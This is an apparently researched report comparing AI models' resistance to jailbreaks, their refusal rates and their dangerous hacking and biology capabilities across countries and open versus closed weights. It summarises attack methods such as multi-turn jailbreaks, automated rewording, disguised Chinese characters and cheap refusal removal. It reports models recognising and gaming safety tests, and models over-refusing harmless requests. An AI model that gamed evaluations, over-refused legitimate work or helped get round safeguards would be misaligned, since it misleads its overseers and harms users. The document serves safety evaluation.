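| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 12.6% |
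| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 7.9% |

All 15 models come from the same country and have the same release policy, yet their rates differ by as much as 80 points, so neither developer origin nor openness can explain the differences. The five Claude models are within about five points of each other, but Google's results suggest that a single company's models can be inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro was among the weakest closed models, while Gemma had the best multi-turn result among the open ones. However, those two scores come from different tests, and Gemma's size makes its result harder to interpret.

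The gap between the closed models' average of 27.5% and the 64.2% for the open ones doesn't show that open weights more than double the risk, because Cisco used different prompts in the two studies and also seems to have counted differently. By its own description, it scored whole conversations in 2025, whereas in 2026 it scored individual attacks, which averaged 4.8 per conversation. If each attack on GPT-5.4 had an independent 24.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 4.8 attacks succeeded would be 1 − (1 − 0.247)^4.8, or about 74%. Attacks within one conversation aren't independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but counting by conversation instead of by attack can by itself turn a low rate into a high one.

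Switching on extended reasoning in the same Grok model, under the same test, was associated with a 45-point drop in multi-turn attack success. That is more than twice the gap between the Chinese and American averages in the 2025 study. Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5-Air can all run with or without extended reasoning, and Cisco's 2025 paper doesn't specify which mode it used. The effect may differ in other models, but testing the three Chinese models in a different mode might have produced a noticeably different Chinese average.

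The second study also found that all three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message attacks. The attack success rate for Nova Micro fell from 64.9% with single messages to 30.9% with multi-turn attacks, while the rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. A ranking based on single-turn tests can therefore be badly wrong for longer conversations, and vice versa.

Cisco chose many of these prompts because they had worked well before, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users would get harmful answers. But FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation with nothing to sell, provides some support for the differences Cisco found between models. It measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four closed American models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable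 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Those two models are from xAI and Google, whose models also did worst in Cisco's study.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, gives more recent rates. In its tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both rates are low compared with those in the Cisco studies, though developers also have particular reason to guard against this harm.

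### Newer results for Mistral and other open-weight models

Mistral has released several models since Large-2. It reports a high refusal rate on hacking requests for Mistral Large 4, much better than Cisco's figures for Large-2 would suggest, but that rate doesn't come from a multi-turn attack test. In Cisco's study, gpt-oss-20b resisted about 94% of single-message attacks but failed against 40% of multi-turn attacks.

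Mistral still does poorly in outside assessments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Mistral came last of nine companies with 0.33 points, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and an A is worth 4. DeepSeek (0.47) and xAI (0.65) also failed, so the three failing companies are from France, China and the United States. On current harms, the part of the index closest to model behaviour, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, ahead of Meta's D−. The overall grade covers governance and disclosure as well as behaviour, so Mistral's low score may partly reflect how little it publishes. The grade doesn't measure how often an attack on Mistral Large 4 would succeed.

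In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude, a closed American model, with open-weight models from Moonshot AI, Nvidia and DeepSeek on well-known safety benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi, a Chinese model, scored almost the same as Claude, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American model, scored within 1.4 points of Claude. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also Chinese, averaged 78.9 out of 100, against 93.6 for Nemotron.

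Ubicloud's commercial interest is probably the opposite of Cisco's, since a cloud company can earn money from hosting open-weight models. The larger problem is that these benchmarks have become too easy. Three of the four models refused 96% to 99% of the harmful prompts in one standard set, and none of the stored jailbreaks in another set worked on those three. The results show that DeepSeek's model was still vulnerable to attacks that its rivals resisted, but not how well those rivals would resist an attacker who adapts.

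### Monitoring by Concordia AI in Beijing

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, runs a platform that regularly tests models from Chinese and Western developers. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers. Open-weight and closed models got broadly similar safety scores, except in biology, where open-weight models did notably worse. On a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100. Only the Claude and GPT families, made by two American companies, stayed above 80 throughout.

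The platform's findings changed in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, summarised the platform's first-quarter report as showing that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, the newsletter reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These indices reflect capability as well as safety, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards got weaker. Some of the increase could also come from changes to the tests, because Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July.

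Concordia AI's newest evaluation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), compares the August version of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its April predecessor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The August version was substantially safer than the April one, but its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, when Concordia switched from ordinary harmful requests to jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies.

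When Concordia AI added filters to the model, its scores under attack rose by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With filters on, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models, but that comparison is biased in DeepSeek's favour if the others ran without filters. It also doesn't apply to copies of the model run without filters, which, according to Concordia AI, broke safety rules much more often. Filtering changed this one model's scores by about as much as the gap between Cisco's Chinese and American averages, or more.

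DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, which is a reason for caution. Concordia says that it agreed its fee in advance and that DeepSeek had no power to review, revise or veto the findings. The published result is unfavourable to DeepSeek, and because a Chinese organisation reported such a large drop, it is harder to dismiss DeepSeek's weakness under attack as an invention of American testers. Selection is still a concern, because a lab that expects a very bad result can decide not to commission a test.

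A newer problem with automated tests is that models also increasingly recognise them. Concordia found that DeepSeek's model often showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated on some standard benchmarks, and advises caution in interpreting those results. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do, in a few months. If models behave better when they recognise a test, earlier comparisons may have made American models look safer than they were, because they recognised tests more often. Any apparent improvement in Chinese models since then could also come partly from recognising tests more often.

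## Refusal of harmful requests asked plainly

When testers make a harmful request once, without a jailbreak, Chinese models sometimes respond more safely than American ones. This is hard to reconcile with how DeepSeek's models performed under attack.

### Requests for help with terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each prompt got one answer, with no jailbreak and no follow-up. The prompts covered 26 of about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI. Some prompts declared a harmful intent, some gave no purpose, and some gave a benign one such as research.

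The models fully refused 57% of the time, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. A tester who read only the first sentence of each answer would therefore report a refusal rate of 72%. About a third of all responses gave an attacker useful help beyond what they could easily find with a web search.

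Models complied with 17% of requests that declared a harmful intent, but with 42% when the same technical content was presented as research. Claiming to be a researcher takes no skill, so the distinction between asking plainly and attacking is less clear than it sounds. Refusals also depended on the weapon. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms.

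Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two Mistral models ranked lowest, along with two open-weight models that had been deliberately modified to remove their refusals. The modified models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The three safest models come from three different countries, and Tech Against Terrorism concludes that whether a model was open or closed "was not the dividing line" either.

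The pilot is too small to support a finer ranking. It has about 92 responses per model, so each model's refusal rate has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. A weak model can also look safe when safety is measured by how much its answers would help an attacker, because its answers aren't very useful.

### Requests about biology and seizing power

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 15 biology requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Each asked for practical steps towards something harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. They put each request to 19 models five times. To measure over-refusal, they also asked the models for help with ordinary protein design on harmless human proteins. These are the results for the open-weight models:

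| Model | Country | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 100% | 91.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | United States | 89.3% | 0.4% |
| GLM-5 | China | 73.3% | 0.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 72.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 Next | China | 48.0% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 14.7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 1.3% | 0.0% |
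| Mistral Large 3 | France | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The six Chinese models refused 52% of the harmful requests on average and the two American models 45%, but almost no model was close to its group's average. The Chinese models' rates ranged from 1% to 100%, and the American models' rates were 1% and 89%. Kimi K2.6 refused every harmful request, but it also refused nearly all the harmless ones. Nemotron did better, refusing most of the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones.

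Weidener and colleagues tested whether a lab's country affected how often its models refused the harmless requests. They found no effect (p = 0.393), but warn that the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

*PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark on a quite different subject, came closer to finding a difference between countries. It tested 24 models on requests for help in shifting power, including outright power grabs, of which they refused 23.6%. The odds of refusal were 2.32 times as high for Chinese models as for American ones, so if American models refused 10% of some set of requests, Chinese models would refuse about 20%. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067), so it neither establishes a difference nor rules one out. Models that refused a lot of one type of request also tended to refuse a lot of the others, including harmless controls,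 which suggests that refusal rates partly measure general caution.

### Harms that are specific to a region

The largest gap in favour of Chinese models comes from *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark for AI used in schools. *ELBench* tested nine models. Its safety questions included 250 requests that a model should refuse and 100 jailbreak-style prompts. Higher scores are better in both columns.

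| Model | Developer origin | Harmful requests refused | Score on jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-InnoSpark | China | 99.7% | 72.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 99.0% | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 97.0% | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 94.7% | 43.0 |
| InnoSpark-235B | China | 75.4% | 56.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | China | 61.1% | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 50.4% | 90.2 |
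| Gemini 3.5 Flash | United States | 42.0% | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 39.5% | 100 |

Four of the six Chinese models refused between 94.7% and 99.7% of the harmful requests, while the American models refused between 39.5% and 50.4%. Every model answered at least 98% of a separate set of legitimate questions that sounded sensitive, so blanket caution doesn't explain the difference.

What counted as harmful partly explains this. Some requests concerned what Jiang and colleagues call region-specific content, such as state governance, "core values", and ethnic and religious matters. Others concerned universal harms: privacy violations, illegal activity and dangerous instructions. An American developer has little reason to train a model to refuse the region-specific requests, and many users outside China would consider such a refusal a fault.

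To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues took the gap between the refusal rates of Chinese and American models on region-specific content and subtracted the gap on universal harms. This difference-in-differences was 28.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.8 to 38.5.

The Chinese models in the table refused 88% of all requests on average and the American models 44%, a gap of 44 percentage points. If half the requests were region-specific, the gap would be about 58 points on those and 29 points on universal harms. Region-specific content would then account for about a third of the overall gap. A more lopsided split would change these figures, but the gap on universal harms can't fall below about 15 points. So the Chinese models refused more of the requests that nearly everyone would want a model to refuse.

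That remaining gap is harder to interpret. The American models scored between 84% and 100% on a related task that called for steering harmful requests towards something constructive. They may have also redirected some requests where ELBench required a flat refusal. The three American models are also closed, so the benchmark has no American open-weight model to compare with DeepSeek's.

The order changed on the jailbreak-style prompts. GPT-5.4, which had refused the fewest plain requests, got a perfect score, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to last place. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.2 across the nine models, which is too few to distinguish that from no relationship. The results don't divide neatly by country either. ByteDance's Doubao, a closed Chinese model, resembles GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Gemini did poorly in both.

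A Shanghai government education fund paid for the work, and some of its authors appear to have helped build the InnoSpark models. There is little sign that this biased the results, since the two InnoSpark models came last overall in the benchmark. The choice of what to count as harmful matters more, and Jiang and colleagues say that their safety scores apply to one education-oriented standard.

### Requests to write propaganda

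A model may also refuse a harmful political request to avoid politics rather than harm. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this in *InfoOps Bench*. Every week, they collect about a million articles and posts from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources and pick out 50 claims that would do serious damage if people believed them. They then ask models to write social media posts promoting each claim, using four prompts that range from a bare request to one that casts the model as a news influencer. None of the prompts mentions disinformation or the claim's source. The scores exclude any claim that a fact-check found to be true.

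Quelle and colleagues then asked for posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO, and about 50 well-supported claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The main test covered 17 models, and the controls covered 19. The table shows how often seven open-weight models wrote a post that kept or strengthened the claim.

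| Model | Country | Propaganda claims | Harmless political facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | France | 91% | 96% | 98% |

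On propaganda alone, the Chinese open-weight models look somewhat safer than the American ones, complying with 57% of requests on average compared with 72%. Compliance among closed American models varied widely by company: 9% to 13% for Anthropic's, 44% to 54% for OpenAI's current models and 64% to 66% for Google's.

The last two columns make the Chinese average much less reassuring. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 67% of the state propaganda claims but 18% of the well-grounded criticisms of China. Kimi K3 wrote posts for both at about the same rate. GLM-5.2 showed almost no sign of avoiding criticism of China, but it also wrote posts for most of the propaganda claims.

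Quelle and colleagues conclude that censorship partly explains the low compliance of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. That is plausible, but their control can't show how much it explains, because it measures reluctance to criticise China. The propaganda comes from Russia, Iran and China itself, and presumably criticises China only rarely. The DeepSeek results also suggest that a strong aversion to criticising China does little to stop a model from writing propaganda. Moonshot's Kimi K3 declined most of the propaganda but wrote 88% of the posts about harmless political facts, so it wasn't simply refusing to discuss politics and probably recognises some of the harm.

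Some non-Chinese models are also reluctant to criticise China, though less so than Chinese models. OpenAI's models were 12 to 18 points less willing to write the China-critical posts than the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 5 was 14 points more willing.

On this task, Mistral's models were also the most likely to make the claim more harmful than the original, for example by inventing details. They did so in more than 60% of their responses. They also came last or joint last in the terrorism and biology tests, excluding models that had been modified to remove their refusals. A broader safety index, EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026), ranked Mistral Large 3 last of 14 models and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next second. None of these tests included the newer Mistral Large 4.

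### Small models and disguised Chinese

Most of this evidence concerns large models, and two of the benchmarks used only English. *CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Chinese open-weight models with harmful requests in Chinese. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. The researchers sent the same requests both plainly and with the sensitive words disguised in ways that Chinese internet users already use to get past censors, such as replacing characters with others that sound alike, spelling words in Latin letters, or inserting invisible characters.

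Each model gave unsafe answers to between about 31% and 39% of the disguised requests. Disguising the requests made Alibaba's Qwen3-8B give unsafe answers 48% more often, averaged over six kinds of harm, but made Tencent's Hunyuan-7B give them slightly less often.

Working back from the published changes gives approximate rates for the undisguised requests:

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain Chinese | Unsafe answers, disguised Chinese |
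|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 35% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 39% | 36% |

Qwen3-8B was much safer than the Hunyuan model when harmful requests were made plainly, but the difference almost disappeared when the requests were disguised. Much of Qwen3-8B's protection seems to have depended on recognising particular words. A model from Alibaba, which also develops Qwen, judged the answers. This could have favoured Qwen3-8B, but it wouldn't easily explain why its lead over Hunyuan shrank so much when the requests were disguised.

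All ten models in CSSBench are Chinese, so it can't be used to compare countries. But it shows that two models from the same country, tested in the same language on the same harms, can rank differently depending on whether the tester words the request openly.

### Why refusal and robustness rankings differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 94.7% of the harmful requests in ELBench but wrote posts for 62% of the propaganda claims in InfoOps Bench, most likely because the two benchmarks test different harms. ELBench includes subjects that Chinese content rules cover, and a teacher would recognise its requests as out of bounds. A request for a social media post looks ordinary unless the model detects that the claim in it is dangerous. Attack tests such as Cisco's and CAISI's focus on harms like malware and phishing, where Chinese developers have no political reason to be especially strict.

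A direct test of this explanation gave an uncertain result. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared four Chinese and four American models on 58 political and 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The Chinese models' refusal rate minus the American models' was 18.4 points higher on the political requests than on the non-political ones. But when they reassigned the country labels at random, about a quarter of the assignments produced a difference at least that large. The effect also disappeared when they left out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. The list of harms clearly matters in ELBench, but the direction and size of its effect may vary.

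The language of a request can also affect whether and how a model declines it. Developers are likely to train hardest against the phrasings they see most, which for a Chinese lab are in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for instance by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A tester who counts only explicit refusals would therefore underestimate how often these models withhold help in Chinese.

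Jailbreak tests, by contrast, can make a model look safer in languages it handles badly. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that refusals of jailbreak prompts by small Llama and Qwen models rose by 28 and 41 points in Bengali. When the models did answer, their answers were also less harmful outside English, probably because they followed the long role-play instructions less competently.

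Results also depend on the service used to test a model. Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts in InfoOps Bench before Kimi K3 could answer, and Quelle and colleagues counted those as refusals. If Kimi had complied with the blocked prompts at the same rate as the rest, its compliance rate would have been about 33% instead of 24%. The filter therefore explains only a small part of Kimi's low compliance rate, and people who download the weights don't get the filter. Filters affect the results of American models too. According to Weidener and colleagues, all of the Claude models' refusals of the 15 harmful biology requests came from a filter around the model.

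A host's filter may also have affected the results for Kimi K2.6. Weidener and colleagues tested it through a hosted service, where it refused more biology requests than GLM-5. CAISI ran it from downloaded weights, and it answered more biology questions than the newer GLM-5.2. The two tests also used different questions and different GLM versions, which could explain the reversal too.

A model that refuses plainly worded harmful requests can still answer reworded versions, even when the harms, language and endpoint are the same, because it may have learned mainly to react to openly harmful wording. Liu and colleagues measured both refusal and robustness to rewording in the same models. Whenever a model refused, an automated program reworded the request up to 64 times to try to get an answer. The program succeeded with 74.5% of the English requests that the Chinese models had first refused.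 At that rate, a model that refuses 90 of 100 plainly worded requests would still refuse only about 23 of them after rewording. Across all the models, how often a model refused was essentially unrelated to how well its refusals withstood rewording.

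## Dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and hacking

The harm someone can do with a released model depends on both what the model can do and how readily it agrees to help. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, describes capability as the limit on how much a model could help. The model's guardrails and disposition then determine how much of that help it gives.

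Suppose model A can complete 50 of 100 dangerous tasks but refuses nine requests in ten, while model B can complete only 20 and refuses nothing. As downloaded, A gives working help with about 5 tasks and B with 20. If someone removes A's refusals, A helps with 50 tasks, while B still helps with 20.

### Capability and uplift

A capability benchmark tests what a model can do on its own, whereas uplift depends on what people achieve with its help. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate or understate uplift. A model that scores well on written biology questions may be little use to a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong, and one that never completes an attack alone may still save an experienced hacker days of work.

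The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose 20% of people would succeed at some harmful task with a search engine, 30% with an open-weight model that is already available, and 32% with a newly released one. The new model's uplift over a search engine is 12 percentage points, but publishing it adds only 2. A lab could fairly cite the smaller figure to defend a release, but if every lab does so, the small increases in success rate can add up to a large one.

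Some testers use "uplift" more loosely. Tech Against Terrorism, for example, graded the models' answers for uplift but did not watch people use them.

None of the evaluations below that tested Chinese models compared people working with and without the model, so they can't show whether a Chinese open-weight model gives more uplift than an American or French one.

### Kimi K3 against the leading American models

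UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026, just before Moonshot published the weights. One of their two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw, from early ones such as causing a crash to the highest, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

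The table compares Kimi K3's score with others on the same benchmark. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the leading US models, which the two institutes did not name. Z.ai reported the GLM-5.3 score itself, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
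| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Leading US models, average | Closed | 76.2% | Shen |

The two scores for GLM-5.2 come from reports published about two weeks apart, and they probably differ because of a change in the set-up or ordinary variation between runs. Kimi K3 scores 8 to 11 points higher, depending on which GLM-5.2 score is used.

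Kimi K3 scored 32% but achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so on 20 of them on average. The score gives credit for partial progress, so a model that reached 5 of the 16 milestones on every flaw would score 31% without building a complete exploit. Zero out of 41 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, which is still far below the US models' 49%.

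ExploitBench covers one component of one browser, and models rank differently on other hacking tests. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and several American models on 285 "capture the flag" puzzles, which require breaking into a system to find hidden text. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, the reverse of their order on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, proportionally closer to those two models than it was on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 has no score on these puzzles, so the estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

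The other test of Kimi K3 was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Even a 10% success rate could be useful to an attacker, because ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But an attacker can only rely on repeated attempts where failure has no consequences, as in this simulation, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The simulation also contains a route that its designers deliberately included. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial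 access.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, so this comparison of ability is fairer than the comparison of willingness in CAISI's refusal tests.

### How many months open models trail closed ones

UK AISI measures the gap by finding a leading closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. For the main comparison, it used 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that require ten years' experience.

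GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

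That range makes DeepSeek look better than it is. V4-Pro did worse in the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks is probably more than seven months. It is hard to say why, because a model can stall when it lacks the skill for the next step or when it loses track of a long plan.

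CAISI calculates the lag differently. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^(460/400)), so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

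By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier across five fields, including hacking. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. Some of CAISI's were not public, and developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, so CAISI's figure is probably more accurate.

Both estimates compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, so they don't isolate the effect of country. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. An American open-weight model might trail the closed American ones by at least as long.

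For defenders, the lag is preparation time. They can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become downloadable.

Price also matters to attackers. UK AISI estimates that one full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs make an attacker much more likely to get past steps that the model completes only occasionally, though they don't help with steps it can never complete.

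### GLM-5.3 and the next jump

In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat these gains. GLM-5.3 soon provided some evidence on whether they would.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

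Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, which used flaws in open-source projects, the rates were 4% and 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

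An open-weight model had therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview on these tests about four months after that model's announcement. But the leading American models in the July test had higher scores, averaging 76.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview when CAISI tested it. Anthropic's comparison shows that GLM-5.3 had reached a level that Anthropic once considered too dangerous to release, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the leading models.

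The remaining gap is clearer in longer attacks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but never a whole scenario. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it was less reliable. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds once in many tries gets the same credit as one that always succeeds.

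Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on "safeguarded" Claude models. If Claude's safeguards included the filters around Anthropic's public models, this again compares a filtered service with bare weights. But the success rates against GLM-5.3 are high regardless, which suggests that Z.ai's two-week delay did little to make the model hard to misuse.

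Removing GLM-5.3's refusals altogether costs about $1,200, according to Vonk. That is more than FAR.AI needed to jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix a jailbreak, whereas anyone with a modified copy of GLM-5.3 can keep using it and pass it on.

Defenders benefit from the same abilities. Z.ai and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, considers this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

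Both could be right about different targets. A large software company can use GLM-5.3 to fix flaws in its own code before attackers exploit them, but a hospital running old equipment has to wait for someone else's fix and then install it. Open release probably helps organisations with good security staff much more than those without.

### Biology and chemistry

There is less evidence on biology than on hacking, and less still on chemistry. One reason is that testers can cheaply and safely test an exploit by running it on an isolated computer, but they have no comparable way to test instructions for a biological weapon.

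General science tests suggest that Chinese open-weight models are closer to the frontier here than in hacking. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and FrontierScience includes problems from science olympiads. These are CAISI's results, with ExploitBench for comparison:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 74.5% | 21.4% |
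| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 73.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 79.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 83.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 79.0% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but little more than half as high on ExploitBench. This is partly because every model scores near the top of GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for differences. Exam knowledge is also a poor guide to whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work, because much of that work depends on practical skill.

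SaferAI tested tasks closer to misuse and, according to The Next Web, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that benchmark.

This is strong evidence that the two models behave differently, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 made the wrong choice each time. The biology tasks were dual-use, meaning the knowledge also has legitimate applications, and a model that refuses all such work is no use to vaccine researchers. Opus 4.7's refusals also made its ability harder to measure. A tester who scored every refusal as a failure would conclude that Opus was bad at hacking, which is why UK AISI and CAISI switch off the filters on American models when they test ability.

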